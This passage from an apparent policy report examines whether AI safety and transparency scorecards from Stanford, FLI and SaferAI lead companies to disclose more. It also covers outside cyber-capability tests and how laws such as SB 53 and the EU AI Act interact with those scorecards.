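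The test may also understate what the models can do, since AISI said that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model might improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It tested them with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get them to do.

A different test of the same model gave a less extreme result. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used a set of challenges based on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at the three lower levels. These results suggest that OpenAI's models improved a lot from a low but nonzero starting point, whereas AISI's result alone could suggest that they went from no ability to complete success.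 Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what models find difficult.

In direct tests, as in companies' own tests, a model's failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. Outside testers also need companies to give them a suitable version of the model, and each test covers only a small part of what the model can do.

These tests don't yet give graders a way to rank companies. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test models from other companies. It had tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on the older, easier Last Ones simulation, and the first version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

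## Do scorecards make companies disclose more?

Scorecards have led companies to publish some information they had kept private, mostly because the graders asked for it. Disclosure has improved less for evaluations than for easier subjects. There is much less evidence that companies change their behavior to earn a better grade. Several leading companies weakened their safety commitments while outsiders were grading them, which lowered their grades only a little.

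### The theory behind a public grade

In theory, a public comparison embarrasses the companies at the bottom, gives those at the top something to advertise, and shows legislators what to require. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, the paper on the Stanford index's second edition, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) also expect an index to help inside companies, because it sets concrete targets and employees who already want more openness can use it to argue their case. Customers can put pressure on companies too. Some companies told the Stanford team that they took part because customers had asked how transparent their products were.

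One precedent for AI scorecards is a 2018 index that ranked 26 large technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. According to Bommasani and colleagues, a researcher named Kogen later read the index team's internal documents, interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced the companies. The evidence on AI scorecards is thinner and comes mostly from the groups that publish them.

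### What companies published when asked

In 2024, when the Stanford team first asked companies to write their own reports, the 14 companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The new information added 14.2 points to the average score, raising it from about 44 to 58. All eight companies that had been in the first edition improved their scores, by an average of 19 points.

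Companies' scores improved by very different amounts. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and published its first model card for Jurassic-2, the model the team was scoring. OpenAI gained one point. Its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

The results for the lowest scorers fit fairly well with the theory that embarrassment makes companies disclose more. Amazon, Inflection and AI21 Labs scored lowest in 2023. Amazon and AI21 Labs then made two of the three largest gains in 2024 and kept most of them in 2025, despite the new indicators. Inflection declined to take part again. But low scorers also have the most easy points left to earn, so they might have improved the most anyway.

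Most of the new information in 2024 covered computing power, rules for users and the workers who prepare training data, rather than evaluations. Several companies earned points on labor by stating that they used no outside workers. Twelve of the 14 companies described their models' risks, but only five earned the point for evaluating unintentional harms, such as bias, and only four for evaluating intentional harms, such as disinformation. Bommasani and colleagues found very little progress on evaluations of safeguards.

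Some of the disclosures didn't last. AI21 Labs and Writer both revealed the carbon emissions from building their models for the first time in the 2024 round. A year later, AI21 Labs no longer gave a figure.

Wan and colleagues say the 2025 index led some companies to make new disclosures about how they protect their models from theft, but they don't say how many. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had made security commitments to the Biden administration, and found that 11 had published nothing by the end of 2024 about keeping their commitment to prevent model theft. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, but the two studies cover different sets of companies.

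FLI's survey provides the best examples of disclosures about evaluations, because FLI publishes the answers in full. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai each gave an unflattering answer that is hard to dismiss as publicity. OpenAI's was about when outsiders tested GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's was about the changes it made after testing, and Z.ai's was about its lack of outside tests.

Scorecards can also discourage disclosure. FLI's panel criticized OpenAI for the timing it disclosed, and a company that expects the same treatment may leave the question blank.

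Sixteen of the survey's 35 questions concern whistleblowing, which matters for evaluations because an employee may be the only person who can reveal that a company misreported a test. According to the Future of Life Institute, only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy by July 2026. Meta and Google DeepMind had shared details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

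Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reports that FLI's president, Max Tegmark, listed Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy among companies' improvements over time. FLI's questions may well have prompted this openness. But Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, and Kulp doesn't quote Google on why it shared the information.

### Who stopped taking part

The number of companies writing reports for the Stanford index fell from 14 of the 19 invited in 2024 (74%) to seven of the 23 invited in 2025 (30%). All seven had taken part the year before.

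Not all of the companies that dropped out refused to take part. Wan and colleagues contacted Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI in 2025, and none of the four wrote a report, though Anthropic discussed its provisional scores with the team at length. The paper does not list the other three (Adept, Aleph Alpha and a group led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow) among the companies contacted. The team had decided to leave out developers that released no new foundation model in 2025, and Aleph Alpha had changed its business.

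Of the companies that declined, one said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The third excuse is weak, since the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses.

Declining can also keep a company out of the ranking. The Stanford team wrote reports for six companies it considered too important to omit, but it gave no score to Microsoft, Apple or Nvidia, which all declined. Microsoft had scored near the average in 2024. Declining makes sense for a company that expects a bad score and thinks the team will leave it out.

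FLI grades companies whether or not they answer its survey. Five of the eight companies it graded in December 2025 answered, as did five of the nine it graded in July 2026. Meta was the only American company that didn't answer in December. In July, Meta answered and xAI did not, for the first time since the index began.

Tegmark is more positive. He told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first and that the current level of participation "shows that they care". He also said the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, though Axios quotes no company confirming this.

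### How companies defend themselves

Mistral, which came last in July, told Axios that FLI's approach penalizes companies that let anyone download their models. It said its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models that outsiders can examine are a check on a handful of companies deciding what is safe for everyone.

Mistral has a point about some of FLI's indicators. One measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to prevent once people have their own copy. But this doesn't explain Mistral's F for Risk Assessment, because a company can test a model for dangerous capabilities and publish the results before releasing it for download, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Mistral also scored low on the Stanford index, for a model that people could not download.

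Google has given the most detailed reasons for withholding information. In its report for the Stanford index, it argued that details about training data could help attackers corrupt the data and figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods. It also said the industry has no standard way to report environmental effects. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic used the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators.

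Some of these arguments are reasonable, but they have little to do with evaluations. None of the reasons Wan and colleagues list for Google concerns the results of safety tests. A company could keep its training methods secret and still disclose how many attempts its testers gave a model.

### Breaking a promise costs little

In July, the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) reviewers found that the four companies with the highest overall grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. The table compares what FLI reported about each pledge with the company's grade for its safety framework.

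| Company | Change to its pledge | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Now only considers a pause, depending on competitors | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Can adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Effectively dropped the pauses in earlier versions | C+ | C |
| Meta | Weakened its commitment to pause | D+ | C- |

Anthropic is the clearest case because it dropped its commitment between the two editions. One reviewer said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade went up. The panel may have had good reasons, since reviewers also praised Anthropic's detailed thresholds and the outside reviews of its risk reports. We can learn less from OpenAI's grade because the December panel had already graded the latest version of its framework, from April 2025.

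SaferAI's overall ratings also change little when a company does worse on a single criterion. The criterion on pausing makes up only about 3% of the overall rating, and Anthropic scored 50% on it, so a drop to zero would take less than two points off Anthropic's overall rating of 34%. When Google DeepMind removed a specific figure from one of its thresholds, SaferAI lowered its score for thresholds, but the company's overall rating stayed at 20%.

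Anthropic's overall rating from SaferAI also fell, from 35% in July 2025 to 34% in December. A one-point drop is weak evidence that Anthropic's promises got worse. If they did, a drop that small would do little to discourage such changes.

Bad publicity may matter more than the grades. Axios led its story on the July index with the companies' weakened commitments, so readers learned about Anthropic's even though its framework grade had improved. None of the four companies had restored its pledge when FLI finished collecting evidence.

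Companies can also ignore a scorecard's advice, as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud apparently did after FLI urged them in December to publish basic model evaluations.

### Why large companies end up in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46 in the 2025 Stanford index. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from being near the top.

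They considered whether the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, but knew of no evidence that it does. Some of the companies do have very similar results. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. If each had earned its points on random indicators, they would have matched on about 51. Amazon and Google matched on 82, while Meta matched each of the others on fewer than 70.

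If this explanation is right, a scorecard can discourage companies from being unusually secretive but can't get them to be unusually open. The explanation fits Amazon, which rose from 12 points in 2023 to 39. It fits Meta less well. Meta ranked first in 2023 but had fallen below the other four by 2025, which suggests that fear of a low rank wasn't enough to keep it disclosing.

The companies' resources may explain some of the clustering instead. Wan and colleagues note that large companies have the resources to write detailed policies on how people may use their models, which earn points, while they guard information about how they build the models. Companies with the same legal concerns and the same competitors could end up with similar scores without considering the index.

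### Is the scorecard the cause?

The ideal test of whether a scorecard changes companies' behavior would compare graded companies with similar ungraded ones. Bommasani and colleagues describe a face recognition study that came close to this. In 2017, researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini tested the same companies again and added Amazon and Kairos. The first three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as the first three had in 2017. Industry-wide improvement can't easily explain that difference.

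The second edition of the Stanford index allows a rougher comparison. Eight of its 14 companies had received a public score in 2023, and six had not. The eight scored only about one point higher, even though they had practice with the indicators. Their lead should have been much larger if the earlier scores had pushed companies to improve. This suggests that asking companies for a report increased disclosure more than the earlier scores did.

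Comparing the six new companies with the eight returning ones gives only weak evidence about whether scorecards make companies disclose more. All 14 had volunteered, and the newcomers could read the first edition and prepare for the same questions. Three of the six newcomers had downloadable models, compared with three of the eight returning companies, and developers of such models tended to score higher.

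Changes in method also make the trend hard to interpret. Companies' scores rose in 2024 partly because they could submit unpublished information. Scores fell in 2025, after the team had replaced most of the indicators.

New laws are another possible cause. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) links approaching deadlines in the United States and European Union to the fuller safety frameworks that five companies published or revised. For example, Wan and colleagues note that Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, matching a risk listed in the EU's code of practice. FLI later credited Google DeepMind for covering manipulation, but the code more likely prompted the change than the index did.

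### What the law requires companies to disclose

Laws cover some of the same topics as the scorecards, but companies can't opt out of them. The laws mostly require companies to explain how they manage risk, and leave them much freedom to choose which test results to publish.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines for developers that violate their own frameworks. Kulp described it as the first law to require frontier AI companies to disclose safety information about catastrophic risks. The fines could encourage companies to make vague promises, because it is easier to detect when a company breaks a precise test schedule. The law may therefore discourage the precision that SaferAI's scorecard rewards.

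FLI shows its reviewers relevant parts of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as background. The Illinois law has the strictest checking requirements, but its annual outside audits don't begin until 2028, so no company has yet had to publish an audit report under it.

In Europe, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Wan and colleagues, writing that December, gave August 2, 2026 as the date when penalties would begin. Companies that don't sign the code of practice have to show in another way that they comply. Companies that sign give most of the information to the regulator. The code only encourages them to consider making their documentation public, though the Act requires a public summary of training data.

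A company could therefore meet all its European duties and still score badly on a scorecard that counts only public disclosures. Mistral had signed the whole code by December 2025 and scored 18 in that year's Stanford index. The index does not measure whether Mistral's evaluations satisfied the AI Office.

### Have scorecards influenced laws?

Wan and colleagues say that policymakers incorporated the first Stanford index into the AI Act's transparency requirements and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. This is the most direct claim that a scorecard has shaped legislation, but they give little evidence for it, and they don't identify a provision that came from the index or quote a legislator who used it.

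The link to the EU's code is easier to document, because Rishi Bommasani was one of the code's 13 independent authors and could have applied lessons from the index. But the EU may have wanted an expert on AI transparency even without the index, and his involvement doesn't show which parts of the code came from the index.

Laws also influence scorecards. The Stanford team matched its 2025 indicators on training data to the EU's template for public summaries, and expects scores on them to rise as companies comply with the law. If they do, the next edition will show an increase in transparency caused by the law.
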